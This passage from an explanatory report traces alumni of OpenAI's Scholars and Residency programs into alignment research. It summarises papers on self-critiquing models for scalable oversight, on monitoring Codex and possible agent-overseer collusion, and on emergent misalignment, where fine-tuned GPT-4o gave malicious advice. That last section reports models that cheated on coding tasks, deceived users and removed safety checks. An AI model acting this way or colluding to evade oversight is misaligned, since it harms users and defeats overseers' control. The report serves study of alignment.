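Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, aimed its own residency at more senior people in late 2026. It invited professors, technical founders and experienced engineers to do AI research for six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Like OpenAI in 2018, it didn't require a background in machine learning.

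It is unclear whether OpenAI will run another round in 2027. Searches turn up no call for applications. The 2026 posting went up on December 2, 2025, and was gone from another job site by January 6, so a new one may not be out yet.

### Stipends again, for safety research

In April 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which is in some ways closer to the Scholars Program than the Residency is. The fellowship offers outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and expects them to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work remotely or from Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

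These fellows, however, must study the safety and alignment of AI systems, whereas Scholars could work on subjects such as music or medicine. OpenAI listed topics including safety evaluation, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. It selects fellows for their research ability, so the fellowship is not for beginners. Applicants do not have to belong to an underrepresented group. OpenAI did not state the size of the stipend in its announcement.

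Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems, which makes it harder for them to study unreleased models or the company's own safeguards. Residents may be able to study these because they are employees. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* noted that researchers in such programs usually have no direct say over product releases, and that OpenAI had not explained how it would use their findings.

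OpenAI announced the fellowship only hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* pointed out. The fellowship wasn't necessarily a response to the article, since OpenAI must have needed more than a few hours to arrange mentors, workspace and an application process. OpenAI had promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, but searches turn up no list of the people it chose.

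## Alumni who moved into alignment research

At least seven of the 32 people who finished the Scholars Program went on to do alignment research. The count covers anyone who had a documented job on an alignment or safety team or co-wrote alignment research. The true number may be higher because companies do not publish all their work and searches can miss people.

Jonathan Ward meets both conditions. In 2021 OpenAI said that Ward, a former scholar and fellow, would return the next year as a full-time researcher on its Alignment team. The role was close to his work as a scholar, which was on reward modeling. The other six are counted because of their papers.

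*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes training language models to point out flaws in their own answers. Cathy Yeh, from the 2020 cohort, was one of its three lead authors, and Ward was another of its seven authors. Kamal Ndousse, also from the 2020 cohort, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback.

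Katarina Slama and Pamela Mishkin, from the same cohort, wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with 18 others. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who also worked on the paper, said on the podcast TalkRL that language models are "not necessarily trying to do what you want", because they have only learned to imitate text. The researchers used a reward model and reinforcement learning to correct this, as OpenAI had done earlier for summaries.

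Christina Kim and Tyna Eloundou, from the last cohort, worked on WebGPT (2021) with Karl Cobbe, whom OpenAI listed in its first class of fellows. WebGPT searched the web, quoted useful passages and wrote answers with citations. Schulman said one aim was truthfulness. Raters often knew little about the topic, but the citations let them check whether an answer was right. The other aim was to see whether a language model could use tools, which is less clearly alignment research.

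OpenAI's Residency page calls Eloundou a "Former OpenAI Resident", but this seems to be a mistake, or the page may be using the new program's name for the old one. Eloundou's site has a July 2021 post about "my Scholars project", and WebGPT also came out before the Residency began.

Sam McCandlish, another of the first fellows, was one of Anthropic's founders according to Longterm Wiki, but founding an AI company is not in itself alignment research. Alethea Power, also an alum, worked on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to handle new examples long after memorizing its training data. This is research on how networks learn in general, not on alignment specifically. Jacob Hilton worked on both InstructGPT and WebGPT, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists him as a full-time researcher. His work would certainly count as alignment research, but searches did not confirm that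 he had been a fellow.

### Models that critique their own answers

Human feedback only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones. As tasks get harder, people miss more mistakes, and a model can learn to give answers that merely look good. Researchers call the problem of supervising such tasks "scalable oversight." Saunders and colleagues thought a model could help by suggesting flaws for people to check, since confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one.

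The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Each question called for a summary of one aspect of the text. Paid labelers wrote summaries and critiques, marked whether summaries had flaws, judged whether critiques were helpful, and wrote improved summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on all these tasks together, so the model that wrote a summary could also critique it. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

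In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use or edit. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: labelers found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
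| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries: labelers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Labelers might have accepted bad suggestions just because a model made them. As a check, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid, and the share they judged valid hardly changed with the model's help. Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, though labelers found more serious ones too. The model's critiques were still much less helpful than the ones people wrote.

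Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries had fewer obvious flaws. The researchers also tested whether the models' critiques left out flaws the models could detect. They had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways: by the model's own estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw, and by how serious people thought the flaws identified in its critiques were.

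As an invented example, suppose a randomly chosen summary wins 50 percent of comparisons, one chosen by the model's estimates wins 60 percent, and one chosen by its critiques wins 55 percent. The estimates then contain some information that the critiques don't. Saunders and colleagues found a gap like this for summaries, and it did not shrink as models got larger. That is a problem for the method, because people can only check the flaws a model puts into words. The gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but for addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better than the estimates.

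The study's biggest weakness is that the task was fairly easy. Labelers needed ten minutes at most, but scalable oversight is meant for work that people can't easily judge. The study also had no objective way to score a summary, and labelers agreed only about 75 percent of the time on which critique was better. The models learned by imitating people's critiques, whereas a model rewarded for convincing people might learn to write persuasive critiques of good answers.

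OpenAI has since put AI oversight to practical use. Its job posting *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that has worked on reviewing code and monitoring the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. Code suits this work because running a program can often show whether a reported bug is real. Newer projects also take people out of some decisions. The *OpenAI Safety Team* page from MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, suggests a project on a system that approves or denies an agent's requests for more permissions. Another topic on the page is whether the agent and its overseer might collude.

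### Personas inside a model

Dan Mossing came to the Residency from biology and later worked on interpretability at OpenAI. He was the contact author for a study of emergent misalignment, an effect that other researchers had discovered in GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. After they fine-tuned the model on code with security holes, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

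In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect advice about cars told them to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also made it misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

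To find out why, the researchers looked at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
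2. They turned these features up in the original model to see which ones caused misbehavior, and turned the strongest ones down in misaligned models to see whether the misbehavior stopped.
3. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly, to work out what each one represented.

Turning a feature up or down takes simple arithmetic:

h′ = h + c × d

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and c sets the strength. A positive c turns the feature up and a negative c turns it down.

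Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in quotes from morally questionable characters and in prompts meant to get around a model's rules by telling it to play a role. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

They suggested that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, including bad ones. If it is then trained on dangerous medical advice, imitating a villain predicts that text better than imitating a helpful assistant. Training therefore strengthens the model's tendency to imitate a villain, including in other ways. This would explain how a model trained on bad advice about cars can end up suggesting bank robbery.

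The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. In the mixtures the researchers tried, misbehavior appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After the researchers took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned.

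But this was an easy case because the researchers already knew what misbehavior to look for, could detect it automatically, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. They also used a model to write most of the bad data. When they trained GPT-4o on real human answers, misaligned responses appeared mainly when the model was also becoming incoherent.

The main test also missed some problems. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on it, but they were more likely to deceive users or remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat, so looking inside the model gave a hint of these problems.

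Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time from models that had behaved well by amplifying individual features. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

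Wang and colleagues picked out their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead identified the persona before making any model misaligned, and compared it with random directions. This is better evidence that the persona exists before bad training and that the training draws on it.

Mossing also co-wrote *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero. The circuits found in these models, meaning the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but it may not show how the model works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear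 Interpretable* (2026) cites a post that raises this objection, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

### What the programs can take credit for

All seven scholars in the count came from the last two cohorts.

| Cohort | Finished | Confirmed in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 |
| 2020 | 7 | 4 (Mishkin, Ndousse, Slama, Yeh) |
| 2020–2021 | 9 | 3 (Eloundou, Kim, Ward) |

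Seven of the 32 scholars, or 22 percent, moved into alignment research. If WebGPT doesn't count as alignment research, Kim and Eloundou drop out and the share falls to 16 percent. The rate for residents can't be calculated because OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of them. Mossing is the only resident confirmed here.

Twenty-two percent seems like a lot for a program that didn't ask applicants to be interested in alignment. Some of these people also changed fields quickly. Slama went from neuroscience to InstructGPT in about two years, and Kim co-wrote the WebGPT paper in the same year she finished the program. Ward said having a mentor, computing tools and a community helped him get to the interesting research questions "a lot faster". The Fellows program also supplied mentors for the Scholars Program. OpenAI's list of 2020 projects shows that Cobbe mentored Jorge Orbay,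 and Slama's mentor, Johannes Otterbach, was another of the first fellows.

Ward may be right about the speed, but people like him might have reached alignment research without the program. The first scholars had already stood out among hundreds of applicants, and Kim had roommates at OpenAI. The best test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed selection, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the data this would require. The objection is stronger for recent residents, who can also enter the field through programs such as MATS, than for scholars in 2018, who had fewer options.

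Searching for papers also misses alumni who tried alignment research and gave up. When the first cohort finished, OpenAI said all eight members were going on to work or teach in machine learning. It does not seem to have reported what they were doing a few years later.

The lack of confirmed cases in the first two cohorts suggests that OpenAI's needs strongly influenced where people ended up. In 2018 OpenAI offered fellows places on teams working on subjects such as robotics and generative models. Schulman turned to human feedback only after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020. The last two cohorts were therefore looking for jobs just as OpenAI had more of this work to do.

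A rough calculation also gives no sign that alumni were especially drawn to alignment. The InstructGPT, WebGPT and self-critique papers have 45 authors between them, counting people once for each paper they worked on. Confirmed alumni account for seven of these, or about 16 percent, which is very close to the programs' one-in-six share of OpenAI's technical staff in 2021. If Hilton was a fellow, the figure rises to 20 percent. But these papers were chosen because alumni worked on them, so even 16 percent is probably too high for OpenAI's alignment research as a whole.

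Many alumni, like McLeavey, went into other work. Kim first joined Applied AI as a software engineer and contributed to ChatGPT and GPT-4. By 2024, according to OpenAI, Kim and the former resident Brydon Eastman were working on post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after pre-training. Post-training can make a model safer, but it also improves the model as a product. Schulman said he started working on human feedback because the next step after GPT-3 was to make language models "actually useful".
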